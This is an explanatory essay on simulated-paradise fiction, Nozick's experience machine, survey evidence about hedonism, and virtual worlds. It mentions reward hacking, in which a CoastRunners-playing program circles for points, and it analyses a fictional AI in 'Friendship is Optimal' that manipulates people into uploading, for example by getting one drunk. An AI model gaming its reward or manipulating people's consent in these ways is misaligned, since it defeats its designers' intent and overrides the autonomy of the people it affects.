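# The Lotus-Eater Machine: simulated paradises in fiction, philosophy and AI

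## What is a Lotus-Eater Machine?

A Lotus-Eater Machine is a fictional device, spell, drug or computer program that traps someone in a pleasant illusion. The name comes from TV Tropes, a website where volunteers catalogue recurring devices in fiction. Typically, a character passes out and wakes in a private paradise, with a warm beach, tables of food and whatever they have always wanted most. The paradise is a hallucination that a captor is using to keep them quiet. Some victims never suspect this, and a few work it out but stay anyway. Others notice a flaw, or decide that life has become too good to be true, and have to fight their way out.

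The entry runs to hundreds of examples from comics, games, films and novels, and many of them carry a moral against escapism. In arguments about artificial intelligence, people cite these stories to make a related point, that a machine could please us and still ruin us. (Readers may also come across the entry at an address ending in "DreamTrap". In November 2025 its text still used the name Lotus-Eater Machine.)

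The lotus-eaters first appear in Book 9 of Homer's *Odyssey*, in a passage of about fifteen lines. Odysseus, blown off course on his way home from Troy, lands in their country and sends a few men inland to find out who lives there. The inhabitants mean them no harm and share their food, the lotus. The men who taste it lose all wish to report back or go home. Odysseus drags them weeping to the ships, ties them up under the benches and orders the rest of the crew to row. Only Odysseus uses force in Homer's version. No one holds the men captive or deceives them about the island, and they want to stay because they no longer care about anywhere else.

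### Four stories

*The Matrix* (1999), a film by the Wachowskis, is the example most people know. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry "Matrix, The" describes humanity living in a shared simulation of the year 1999 while a machine intelligence confines and farms their real bodies. The simulation is not a paradise, since people in it still pay rent and work in offices. But Agent Smith, a program that polices it, tells a prisoner that the first version was perfect and failed because human minds rejected it. He mentions a theory that the machines could not describe a perfect world in code, but he prefers the theory that humans need misery to believe in a world. According to TV Tropes, the sequels reveal that adding suffering did not fix the problem either, and that what people lacked was choice. These explanations cover why people could not live in the perfect version, but leave open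 whether it would have been bad for someone who could.

Cypher, a character in the same film, wants to go back. He belongs to a small crew who have escaped the simulation, and he is sick of cold quarters and gruel. Over a steak he knows to be unreal, he agrees to hand his captain to Agent Smith. In return, the machines are to plug him in again as someone rich and important, with no memory of the outside. Audiences despise him with good reason, because he murders several friends to keep his side of the deal. Without the murders, he would be a man who has tried both lives and prefers one of them, and his choice would be much harder to argue against.

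In *Star Trek: Generations* (1994), nobody runs the paradise. The Nexus is a ribbon of energy that drifts through space, and anyone it sweeps up experiences a life of perfect contentment. Guinan, a character who has been inside, compares it to joy that you could wrap around yourself like a blanket. The film's villain once lost his place there and is willing to destroy whole solar systems to get back. Captain Picard finds the family he never had and nearly stays. Captain Kirk is enjoying himself too, until he jumps a horse over a ravine that always used to frighten him and feels no fear. He realizes that nothing he does in the Nexus matters, and he leaves. By then he isn't deceived and nobody is holding him there, so his objection is mostly about achievement. But Picard has also just asked him to help save millions of lives, so we don't learn whether he would have left for an ordinary retirement.

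"The Menagerie", a two-part *Star Trek* episode from 1966, departs from the usual moral. It reuses footage from an unaired pilot, "The Cage", in which the Talosians, a frail race of telepaths, kidnap Captain Pike and tempt him with illusions. They hope to breed humans who will repopulate their ruined planet. Their other captive, Vina, tells Pike that the Talosians' mental powers became a trap for them, like a narcotic (dialogue reproduced on the blog Right on the Left Coast, 2023). Pike resists and they let him go. Vina stays because the illusion had been hiding her terrible injuries, according to TV Tropes.

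By the time of "The Menagerie", an accident has left Pike unable to move or speak, and he can only flash a light for yes or no. His old officer Spock takes him back to the Talosians without permission and faces a court-martial for it, as Reactor's *Star Trek Re-watch* (2009) recaps. At the end, Kirk asks Pike whether he wants to go, and Pike flashes yes. He will live out his life "virtually free from his useless body", as the fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha puts it. Pike once fought to escape these same aliens and their illusions, but his alternatives have changed, and this time Kirk has asked him what he wants.

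Alan Moore's Superman comic "For the Man Who Has Everything" (1985) is the cruellest of the four. A tyrant, Mongul, sends Superman a plant called the Black Mercy, which fastens onto him and makes him dream that his home planet Krypton never exploded. In the dream he has a wife and children. Krypton then begins to slide into unrest, which his embittered father stirs up, and Superman slowly realizes that he has to give up his son to wake. Mongul chose the plant because Superman could escape only by giving up what he most wanted. He wakes in a rage. In a later comic the plant catches Aquaman and his wife Mera, who spend a day after their rescue mourning a son they never had. Such grief is a real injury, caused as much by the escape as by the dream.

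### What can be wrong with a simulated paradise

These stories contain at least seven separate complaints. The occupant may be deceived about where they are. A hostile captor may be running the place. The occupant may never have agreed to enter and may be unable to leave. The other people in the dream may be puppets with no inner life. The occupant's successes may be fake. The arrangement may also damage the occupant's body or the world outside.

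| Feature | The Matrix | Cypher's bargain | The Nexus | Pike's return | The Black Mercy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Yes | Yes, at his request | At first | No | Yes |
| Hostile captor | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Entry without consent | Yes | No | Yes for Kirk, no for the villain | No | Yes |
| No way out | For nearly everyone | Yes | No | Probably | Only by giving up the wish |
| No other real people | No | No | Mostly | No, Vina is there | Yes |
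| No real achievement | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Harm to the body or the world outside | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the world | No | Yes |

Some of the cells are open to dispute. People in the Matrix meet, fall in love and do each other favours, and it is unclear why a friendship should count for less because it began in a simulated café. It is more doubtful that a promotion at an imaginary company counts. Pike's column is nearly empty, which fits with most viewers finding his ending happy. But his case is weak evidence that illusion is harmless, since almost anything would improve on the life he was leaving.

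Other fiction isolates single features more clearly. In Jack Vance's *The Eyes of the Overworld*, villagers work for decades to earn magic lenses that make their squalid huts look like palaces. They know about the squalor but choose not to dwell on it, so they are deceiving only themselves. In the manga *Negima! Magister Negi Magi*, some characters plan to move a whole world's inhabitants into tailored dreams, believing the inhabitants will otherwise die. According to TV Tropes, the main remaining moral objection is that nobody asked the inhabitants' permission.

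### Why the stories make poor arguments

Someone who finishes *The Matrix* feeling that a simulated life would be horrible may be reacting to the simulation, to the machines farming human bodies, or to both. They might not object to the same simulation without the farm. An experimenter would call this a confound, because several possible causes vary together and the result cannot be attributed to any one of them.

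Plots almost inevitably produce confounds of this kind, because a contented person in a working paradise gives a writer very little to do. Writers usually bring in a villain. Game Rant, a games and film site, observes that simulated lives in fiction might be consumer products but are more often prisons. If there is no villain, the paradise has a hidden harm. In the manga *Naruto*, a man plans to put everyone in the world into a happy dream because he thinks reality has too much senseless death in it. His reason is open to debate, but the dream turns out to exist to drain its victims and turn them into soldiers, which settles the question without testing his argument. Very often the paradise goes bad from inside, as Superman's Krypton does. The same happens to whole societies, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists the doomed society of lotus-eaters among the genre's clichés.

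The choice of hero also matters. Superman, Kirk and Picard all have people to save, so each of them ought to leave even if the dream is the best life he could have. Adventure stories rarely need to distinguish whether a life is good *for the person living it* from whether that person owes something to others.

Stories without these props tend to treat the illusion more gently. In the animated short *Shelter*, a father whose planet is about to die puts his daughter into a virtual world because it is all he has left to give her. In Alastair Reynolds's story "Beyond the Aquila Rift", a kindly alien keeps a stranded pilot in a dream built from his own memories. When the pilot demands to see the truth and cannot bear it, the alien puts him back. Church Life Journal's *Technology Is Not the Issue* argues that the theme is most compelling when the simulation is a last resort for people whose lives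 have become unbearable. These stories are also biased, but in favor of the illusion, because the real world in them is hardly worth having.

Villains still make some sense in these stories. Anyone who lies in a tank while someone else runs the world around them depends completely on that person's goodwill, and it is reasonable to ask why the offer was made. Captivity and hidden harms may be likely to accompany a simulated paradise, even if they are not part of its definition. That is a reason to be suspicious of whoever offers one, which is a different objection from saying that a pleasant illusion is bad in itself.

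### Pleasure without a world

Hedonism about well-being is the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it, which implies that a pleasant illusion cannot be bad in itself. *The Experience Machine*, from God and the Good Life, quotes Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave the view its best-known form, as calling pleasure "the only good" and pain the only evil. The theory does not tell people to be selfish, and a hedonist can care a great deal about harm to outsiders. The checklist still matters to a hedonist, because a captor might switch the dream off or the occupant might painfully discover a lie, but the worry is always about lost pleasure. If the pleasure were certain to last, a hedonist would have to say that Superman was as well off with his imaginary son as he would have been with a real one. The standard philosophical test of that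 claim is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that supplies any experience you want.

A hedonist has no special reason to want a whole world, either. If only pleasure counts, it would be simpler to produce it directly, which is called wireheading. The term has one sense for brains and another for AI systems.

Wireheading, in the sense that concerns brains, goes back to 1954, when the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats and let the animals switch on the current by pressing a lever, which they did again and again. According to The Next Web (2021), a rat seemed not to want to do anything else, and science appeared to have found the brain's reward centre. A wirehead is a person, so far mostly imaginary, who lives like that rat. But lever-pressing measures only how strongly an animal wants the current, and an animal can want something intensely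 without enjoying it much.

In AI, "wireheading" describes a system that gets its reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. Many AI systems learn by trying to increase a number that their designers intend as a measure of success. The Next Web gives the example of a program that two researchers trained in 2016 to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program earned points for collecting items along the course, and it learned to skid in an endless circle picking up the same items instead of finishing the race. A stricter definition reserves the word for interfering with the reward signal itself, as if the program had found where its points were stored in memory and written in a larger number. By that definition, the program only exploited a badly chosen score by playing the game.

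For a human being, a Lotus-Eater Machine differs from a wire that stimulates pleasure in the brain. The wire supplies a feeling that is not about anything, without people or events, real or simulated. The machine supplies a life that has both, and the pleasure comes from what seems to be happening. Someone who values rich experience but does not mind whether it is real could therefore accept the machine and refuse the wire. The machine also usually gives its occupant false beliefs, whereas a person with a wire can know exactly where they are and what the current is doing, and still keep pressing the button. The men Odysseus dragged back to his ships were not deceived either, so in that respect they were closer to wireheads than to prisoners of the machines now named after them.

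Fiction occasionally offers characters both options. In the novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a computer has moved humanity into a simulated universe where nobody can die and people can have whatever they ask for. They can ask for adventures, or they can ask the computer to just stimulate the neurons responsible for pleasure. A strict hedonist should choose between them based only on how good each feels and for how long.

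## Does refusing the machine show that pleasure is not enough?

The American philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the experience machine in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Your body floats in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and neuropsychologists stimulate it so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose the experiences beforehand, two years' worth at a time, and while in the tank you think they are real. Nozick asked his readers whether they would plug in, and he expected most of them to say no.

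Nozick retold the story in *The Examined Life* (1989) and removed most of the ways that someone could be wronged. Lorenzo Buscicchi's Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *The Experience Machine*, reproduces the passage. In this version, "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" provide the machines. Everyone else can have one, so nobody needs you to stay outside and look after them. You enter for the rest of your life and forget having done so. A random device can add suspense by choosing among outcomes you selected in advance. Nozick also wanted readers to compare the machine with an ordinary life, because almost anyone might prefer the machine to a life of torture.

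These stipulations remove the hostile captor, the lack of consent and the harm to people outside. You will still be deceived, although at your own request, and you will still be unable to leave. You will also have no real companions or achievements. This is close to the bargain Cypher makes in *The Matrix*, except that it doesn't involve murder.

Nozick gave three reasons for refusing. First, people want to do certain things, and the machine gives them only the experience of doing them. Captain Kirk left the Nexus for much the same reason. Second, people want to be a certain sort of person. Someone who has spent decades in a tank is not brave or kind, even if they seem to themselves to be acting that way, and Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide" (quoted in the New Statesman, 2025). Third, the machine confines people to a world that somebody designed. Nozick thought that religious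 believers and enthusiasts for psychedelic drugs both hope to reach something deeper.

Nozick then imagined two more machines to supply what the first one lacked, as Agheli (2020) describes in *An Intentionalist Refutation of the "Experience Machine" Debate*. A transformation machine would turn you into any sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine would produce any effect you wanted to have in the world. Nozick thought people would turn these down too. He concluded that they want to live their own lives, in contact with reality, rather than have a machine do it for them.

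### The argument in steps

Hedonism about well-being counts only pleasure and pain, so it seems to recommend plugging in. The argument against it runs roughly as follows:

1. If hedonism is true, life in the machine would be better for you than an ordinary life.
2. Most reasonable people would refuse it, even when they set aside their duties to others.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them in itself, and not just as a source of pleasure.
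4. The best explanation of that, in turn, is that contact with reality really is good for people in itself.
5. So hedonism is false.

Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, give steps 2 and 3 in nearly this form. Step 4 does not follow deductively from step 3. As Buscicchi points out, most people value wealth, but that does not show that someone indifferent to money is mistaken. An inference to the best explanation is more modest. You accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do, and you give it up if a rival explains the evidence equally well. The argument also threatens any other theory on which only mental states matter, such as the view that a life goes well if you *believe* you are getting what you want.

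For about thirty-five years most philosophers thought the argument worked. Most still say they would refuse. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,642 of them responded to the one about the experience machine. About 77% said they would not enter, 13% said they would, and the rest gave other answers. But the question was "would you enter?", and a philosopher with small children might say no whatever they thought of hedonism. In PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts*, the organisers wonder whether they should have asked about rationality instead.

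### Other reasons for refusing

Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) refused. When he asked why, he counted about a third of the refusers as rejecting the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Some mentioned responsibilities to other people. Another 9% gave reasons such as that coming out every two years would be depressing, a problem that Nozick's later version removes. Weijers attributed a further 10% to overactive imagination, because they found the machine scary or unnatural. Buscicchi fairly objects that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. Many people have also seen *The Matrix* before they consider the question, which probably skews their answers.

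Some philosophers also have trouble accepting the thought experiment's terms. Ben Bramble, writing in 2016, takes the remark about suicide almost literally. The machine has to make you forget that you plugged in, and if it does this by replacing your consciousness with a different one, you have died and someone else is having the experiences. A hedonist could refuse to plug in for that reason. Christopher Belshaw adds that an ordinary person who suddenly seemed to rival Proust would find it odd, so the machine would have to alter far more than one memory. Buscicchi replies that the person in the machine is plainly meant to be you. That is right about Nozick's intention, but readers may still worry that they wouldn't survive, and refusals based on that worry don't show whether reality matters to them.

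Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever state one is already in, is the rival explanation that has drawn the most attention. Nozick's readers believe they already live in reality, so either valuing reality or disliking change would lead them to refuse the machine. The bias also affects everyday decisions. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes an experiment in which students received, at random, either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. Only about 10% chose to swap, although random assignment should have given about half of them the gift they liked less. In a study of electricity customers, 60% of those with reliable, expensive power and 58% of those with cheap, unreliable power preferred to keep what they had.

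Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 that one way to check for the bias is to reverse the situation. Felipe De Brigard tried this in 2010, asking students to imagine a stranger telling them that they had spent their whole life so far inside a machine. In the version quoted in the McConnell Center's *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022), the stranger apologises because the machine was meant for someone else, and lets them choose between returning to their real life and staying with no memory of the conversation. De Brigard varied the description of that real life. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results for three versions, and Weijers gives the figure for a fourth, which stressed how different life outside the machine would be.

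| What students heard about their real life | Stay in the machine | Return to reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 54% |
| It is not at all like the life they know | 59% | 41% |
| They are in a maximum security prison | 87% | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

The 13% has had a long career as if it were the general result, and Buscicchi's article presents it that way. It comes only from the prison version, where even someone who values reality highly has a good reason to stay. The other figures are less dramatic and harder to interpret. About 24 students answered each version, so the difference between 54% and 50% is a single student. De Brigard did not give Nozick's original scenario to any of his groups either, and the nearest comparison is with the 84% of Weijers's students who chose reality. Still, a fall from 84% to around half is large, and De Brigard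 took it to mean that people want to keep the life they have been having, real or not. (In De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, risk aversion joins status quo bias as an explanation.)

But reversing the scenario only shifts the bias to the machine's side. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) credits Weijers with spotting this problem. If people are strongly attached to the familiar, then the 54% who gave up everything they knew for a life nobody had described to them overcame that attachment. Something about reality must have drawn them, though for some it may only have been curiosity.

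Weijers tried to make the choice neutral. His students had to advise a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality and must now settle in one of them. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. About 55% of the students recommended the machine, compared with 16% who had accepted Nozick's offer for themselves. With roughly 80 students, 55% is hard to distinguish from an even split but well above 16%.

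Status quo bias is real, but it may account for well under half of that rise. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) measures the effect of three changes to Nozick's story. Cleaning up the wording added 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and giving the stranger a past divided between machine and reality added another 12. Only the divided past tests status quo bias directly. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken the bias, since the adviser's own life is not at stake, but it could also just make people less put off by the idea of living in a tank.

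Changing the device also affects people's answers. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29% of participants accepted the machine, while 53% accepted an "experience pill". A pill is more familiar than a tank, which suggests that science-fiction details put people off. But the pill also lets people feel better while staying in the real world with their real friends. Nozick could therefore cite this result in his favour, since people were much more willing to accept the pleasure when they didn't have to leave the real world.

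In a study at a Chinese university, Kelly Inglis (2021) asked participants to consider a future of universal wireheading, in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives constant, heroin-like pleasure and no simulated world. Only 5.3% thought it a good future that we should try to reach. This is some evidence that people want more than pleasure. However, participants were judging what the world should be like, which is a moral question, and some may have pictured the bliss as boring or disgusting despite the instructions.

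### Can experts or better surveys rescue the argument?

In 2018, Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers are better at this thought experiment than laypeople by giving both groups several versions of it. Buscicchi reports that the philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople ignored the terms of the story or added something to it. One philosopher's reason was "Gf would be sad". Philosophers have also usually learned about the machine from a textbook that presented one answer as correct.

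Basil Smith (2011) objected that such surveys cannot settle anything because people filling in a form are not facing the decision. Buscicchi thinks this is an advantage, since people may judge more clearly when they are not frightened. Buscicchi is probably right if the question is what is good for someone, but the percentages are a poor guide to how many people would get into a real tank. Smith also complained that De Brigard's samples were small and included only students. When Smith ran a similar scenario with a more varied group from two countries, 71% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59% of De Brigard's students. Weijers takes the similarity as a sign that students are not so unusual.

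Smith's most interesting objection is that someone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses every friend and relative they have ever known, and it is not irrational to want to keep them. What looked like status quo bias could be ordinary loyalty. To test this, Weijers offered 140 American adults a cleaned-up version of Nozick's machine, in which they would meet only simulated people, and 42% thought that accepting would be best for them. He made the same offer to another group of 101, but added that all their family and friends had already gone into private machines and would be out of reach either way. In that group, 68% thought that accepting would be best for them.

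Weijers concludes that reality matters less than people do. The result is awkward for Nozick, because many participants evidently saw little value in a real world without the people they loved. It gives hedonists little support either. In the first version, 58% of participants turned down a more enjoyable life with "enhanced versions" of their favourite people, and many of them seem to have done so for the sake of the originals. According to hedonism, replacing a friend with a perfect copy cannot affect your well-being unless you can feel the difference. A hedonist might answer that the second group faced a lonelier and so less pleasant life outside, which would also have made the machine more attractive.

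The participants' own lives also affected their answers. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) found that people offered the first version were more likely to plug in if they were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed during the past week. He warns that some of these links may be flukes, because he tested many variables without correcting for their number. The link with depression is at least easy to understand, since people compare the machine with their own lives rather than with the ordinary life Nozick asked them to consider.

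The refusal rate ranges from 32% to 84%, depending on the wording and on where one's friends are, so it cannot support step 2. People may refuse out of concern for reality, but also out of fear of tanks, attachment to particular people or reluctance to change anything.

### Two lives that feel the same

Several philosophers have responded by dropping the offer to plug in and comparing two lives instead. Roger Crisp, himself a hedonist, described such a comparison in 2006. One person writes a great novel, makes important discoveries, and is brave, witty and in love. A second person has exactly the same experiences from birth to death, inside a machine. Both lives contain the same pleasure, so a hedonist has to say they are equally good for the people who live them. Most people think the first is better. If they are right, how good a life is for the person living it must depend on something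 besides pleasure.

Eden Lin argued in 2016 that philosophers should have used the machine this way from the start. No one in the comparison has to leave their current life or trust a new technology, and we ask which life is better, not which one anybody would choose. Shelly Kagan had made the same kind of comparison in 1994 without a machine. A businessman dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In one version he is right, and in another they have all been deceiving him for their own gain.

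Rowland turned the comparison into a survey. He kept Boris, whose life has been split evenly between the machine and reality, but made the two halves equally enjoyable and the two possible futures equally long and happy. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said Boris should choose reality. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had either ticked the wrong box by accident or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

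The survey did not offer the answer "it makes no difference", which is what a hedonist ought to say. Buscicchi thinks this omission ruins the survey. Rowland has a reasonable reply, because he also asked people to explain their choice. Only one of the 73 indicated they would have picked a neutral option, and most wrote something about reality mattering in itself. People who thought the two lives equally good should also have split about evenly between the two options. Including a neutral option would have been better, but it seems unlikely that most of the 73 would have chosen it.

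A more serious difficulty is that Boris loses no pleasure by choosing reality in Rowland's case. Buscicchi calls this the freebie problem in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, which develops the point in Buscicchi (2021). Suppose you are nearly sure that hedonism is true but allow some small probability *p* that contact with reality is good in itself, in which case it would improve Boris's life by an amount *v*. Choosing reality then has an expected benefit of *p* × *v*. If Boris would lose an amount of pleasure *c* by choosing it, you should recommend it only when *p* × *v* is greater than *c*. Rowland set *c* at zero, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should recommend reality. If *p* is 5% and *v* is 100, the expected benefit is 5, so an extra 10 units of pleasure in the machine would reverse the advice.

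This explains how a near-hedonist could give the same answer as Nozick. It explains the written answers less well, since someone who is hedging would say that reality *might* matter. It also has less force against Lin's version. You can hedge about which life to recommend, but if the novelist's life seems better to you than its copy, and not just safer, that impression still needs an explanation.

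Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that because the real novelist and scientist has done some good in the world and the person in the machine has not, we may be admiring the first life morally and mistaking that for a judgement about how well it went for the person. This is plausible for Crisp's example but less so for Kagan's deceived businessman. His life still seems worse than that of a man whose wife really loves him, even if both employ as many people and give as much to charity.

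A hedonist can also try to explain where the preference for reality comes from. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the ones that seem to conflict with it. False friends usually make people miserable in the end, so we may go on disliking them even in a story that rules the misery out. But Silverstein's argument needs his claim to be true of every desire, and people who turn down the machine look like counterexamples. Without independent evidence for the claim, the comparison of lives that feel identical is still an argument against hedonism.

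Weijers's own survey supplies some of what Rowland's lacks, because choosing reality meant that Boris would give up a great deal of pleasure. About 45% of the students still told him to choose reality. The other 55% were not necessarily hedonists. As Rowland points out, someone can think that contact with reality is good in itself and also that enough pleasure outweighs it.

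## Would a simulated paradise be bad if people chose it?

Suppose someone values reality but decides that living in it means giving up too much, and chooses a simulated paradise knowing exactly what it is. Some complaints against fictional paradises would no longer apply, and a better design could address others.

### When the pleasure is secure

A hedonist thinks that nothing about a simulated paradise is bad for its occupant if the pleasure is certain to last, even if the occupant is mistaken about almost everything. Ordinary lives contain comforting errors too. If a man dies believing that his mediocre poems will outlive him, a hedonist thinks he enjoyed the belief and was no worse off for being wrong.

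The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is not a hedonist but has some sympathy with this choice. A friend of his, who has worked hard to help other people, would happily plug into the machine if humanity had solved its problems. To Carlsmith, plugging in would then look almost like rest.

Carlsmith complains that the usual thought experiment leaves out most of what matters. The machine may or may not contain other conscious people. The occupant may or may not know that the machine exists, and may be right or wrong about the simulated world and, separately, about the world outside. For example, someone who thinks there is milk in the simulated fridge could be right about the simulated milk.

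Carlsmith imagines a case where contact with reality is truly missing. A physicist is trying to work out the laws of her simulated world. The machine sends her data from a particle collider that never ran, even in the simulation, and stops her noticing the mistakes in her reasoning. She is thrilled with a theory that is nonsense. Her friends are crude moving images that the machine makes her find convincing.

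Suppose she is told all this and offered a way out, into a real world where she will be somewhat less happy. According to hedonism, she should stay and forget the conversation, because happiness alone determines what is good for her. Many physicists would leave, and it is hard to say what mistake they would be making, since they wanted to understand physics and have just learned that they don't.

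Carlsmith argues that it is reasonable to care about this, but not that everyone has to. If someone offers you a false but more entertaining history of Rome, and a button that makes you believe it, you can decline simply because you want to know what happened in Rome. Someone who presses the button isn't making a mistake either. This conclusion is weaker than Nozick's, but it has practical consequences. It would be wrong to put the physicist in the machine to make her happy, and also wrong to keep Carlsmith's friend out. But if the objection to a paradise depends on what a person cares about, anyone who can change what the person cares about can remove the objection.

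### When nobody is deceived or alone

David Chalmers, one of the two philosophers behind the PhilPapers survey, argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual worlds are real and that people could live good lives in one indistinguishable from the ordinary world. Rodley (2025), in *The Virtual Society*, sets out how Chalmers's "reality machine" differs from Nozick's experience machine. In Chalmers's version, users know where they are, can leave when they like, and can have friends and family join them. Nobody scripts events beforehand, so what happens depends on users' choices, and Chalmers concludes that users can be "genuinely courageous or genuinely kind".

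In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, Frischmann and Selinger imagine tossing a coin to decide between your ordinary life and a machine life that would feel identical. A hedonist should be willing to toss it. They suspect that most people would refuse, mainly because they value free will and do not want engineers to determine what they do. This is a good reason to avoid Nozick's scripted machine, but not Chalmers's unscripted one.

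Nozick also disliked the idea of confining people to a world somebody designed. Chalmers replies that many of us already live in cities, which are artificial too. Rodley doubts that this would have satisfied Nozick, since people in cities can still see the sky and feel the wind, and what happens in one city affects the rest of the physical world. Rodley adds that Chalmers's wider case depends on his view of what is real. Nozick complained that people in the machine only seem to do things, and Chalmers's answer, that virtual actions are real actions, fails if that view is wrong.

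Rodley therefore grants, for the sake of argument, that simulated worlds are not real, and maintains that people who know they live in one can still do well. This seems right for much of life. If you comfort a grieving friend in a virtual café, you have still comforted your friend, and a chess player loses nothing by moving virtual pieces. But a virtual mountaineer has not climbed a mountain. She knows this, so nobody has deceived her, yet she has given something up if she cared about mountains.

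Even a freely chosen virtual society can give whoever owns its hardware power over its members. Rodley points out that when a town loses power, its residents can still meet and trade with one another. If the servers and backups of a virtual community fail, all its citizens lose it at once, so the hardware's owner controls something as important to them as food and water. Rodley's proposed safeguards include spreading power among many stakeholders and planning for emergencies, but current virtual worlds are not a very encouraging start. Rodley cites a report that describes the user-led government of one such world, Decentraland, as having "no actual authority".

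### Whether AI companions would count as company

People who want a world to themselves, arranged to suit them, cannot easily bring their friends. The obvious solution is to fill the world with intelligent AIs. If the AIs only act like people, the occupant is still alone, and the physicist's problem returns unless the occupant knows this and doesn't mind. If the AIs have minds of their own, the friendships could be real. If the world also kept running after the occupant died, the occupant could work on something lasting, such as a school or a political reform, that would benefit the AIs who remained.

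But the makers of a world like this have to include suffering that they could have left out, because being kind to the inhabitants matters only if their lives can go badly. This raises a moral problem similar to the problem of evil, which is the difficulty theists face in explaining why a good God would allow suffering. Theists can suggest that God had reasons we don't understand, or that allowing suffering is necessary for the sufferers' own freedom. Neither defence is much use to a company that included suffering because a customer wanted a meaningful life.

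The makers could instead create companions who never suffer and are delighted by everything the occupant does. Such companions would consent to anything, because the makers built them to. Even if they were happy, it might be wrong to create a mind for that purpose. None of this justifies a complete ban. For someone like the stranded pilot in "Beyond the Aquila Rift", artificial company might be the only company available, though the makers would still have to consider what the companions were owed.

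### When there is nothing left to do

The complaint about fake achievements is harder to fix by design, because it applies to any world that is comfortable enough. Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a future in which technology has solved every practical problem. Jobs disappear first, but exercise and study also lose much of their point if a pill or an adjustment to the brain gives the same result. Bostrom thinks that pleasure and rich experience would still be worth having, and that people could still have purposes. Some would be artificial, like trying to win a game. Others would depend on ties to particular people or traditions, like keeping a promise, which no one else can do for you.

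A critic might answer with Captain Kirk's ravine, which no longer frightened him because he would have lost nothing by failing to clear it. A goal you invent, and can cancel whenever it gets difficult, has much the same defect. This is a strong reply to the idea that solitary games could fill a life, but it is weaker against goals that involve other people, since you can really lose a match to a friend or let down a choir by not learning your part. So other people would supply some of the missing stakes, provided they are real.

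Rodley uses the name "too-goodism" for the view that a virtual utopia would be bad for its inhabitants because it gave them too much. Chalmers expects virtual worlds to make many goods abundant, so that everyone could have an island. People might feel they hadn't earned what they had, get bored, or be unable to choose among so many options. Rodley thinks a virtual society could deal with these problems, and boredom does look fairly easy to escape if people can leave. Rodley also considers the effect on children, who, unlike the adults, did not choose this life.

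### A worked case: *Friendship is Optimal*

The web novella *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), written under the name Iceman, raises most of these questions together. As TV Tropes summarises the plot, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on *My Little Pony*. Hanna, an AI expert who runs the game studio, builds an AI to manage the game and gives it a single drive, to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. The AI plays the ponies' ruler, Princess Celestia, so fans call it Celest-A.I. It works out how to copy human minds into the game's world, Equestria, a process that destroys the body. Over decades, it persuades nearly everyone to go.

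Equestria is a better place than Nozick's machine. The AI satisfies values, of which pleasure is only one. David, a lonely student, has to learn magic from the beginning, apparently because he values working things out. A physicist who wanted real puzzles could presumably have them. Residents know that they have moved to a virtual world. Most of their companions are made to order, but in the story they are conscious, and the AI gives them the same weight as humans.

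| Feature | Nozick's 1989 machine | Chalmers's reality machine | Equestria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Yes, by request | No | Little about the world itself, much about what lies outside |
| Hostile captor | No | Depends on the owner | No, but the AI has its own goal |
| Entry without consent | No | No for adults | Consent, often uninformed |
| No way out | Yes | No | Yes, the body is gone |
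| No other real people | Yes | No | No |
| No real achievement | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |
| Harm to the body or the world outside | Little | Not necessarily | Yes, on an enormous scale |

The residents' consent is questionable. The AI may upload only people who have agreed, but its rules do not require the agreement to be informed or sober. It uses David's lack of success with women to persuade him. Lars, who works at the studio, gets suspiciously drunk on a single virtual beer before agreeing. After a miserable month as a pony, he asks the AI to change his mind so that he enjoys it. He complains that it should have led him to this conclusion sooner, then realises that it had been doing so all along.

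Lars's story shows how someone could exploit the loophole in Carlsmith's position. By the end he endorses his life, and the AI altered his brain only after he asked. The AI could defend each step as giving him information or letting him choose. Getting him drunk is plainly different from giving him a reason, but most of the AI's methods fall somewhere between the two. An AI that understands people well enough may be able to lead them almost anywhere through a series of conversations that each look innocent. The rule about consent protects people who never give in, such as the last man on Earth, who dies without agreeing, but it offers much less protection to someone the AI can keep working on for years.

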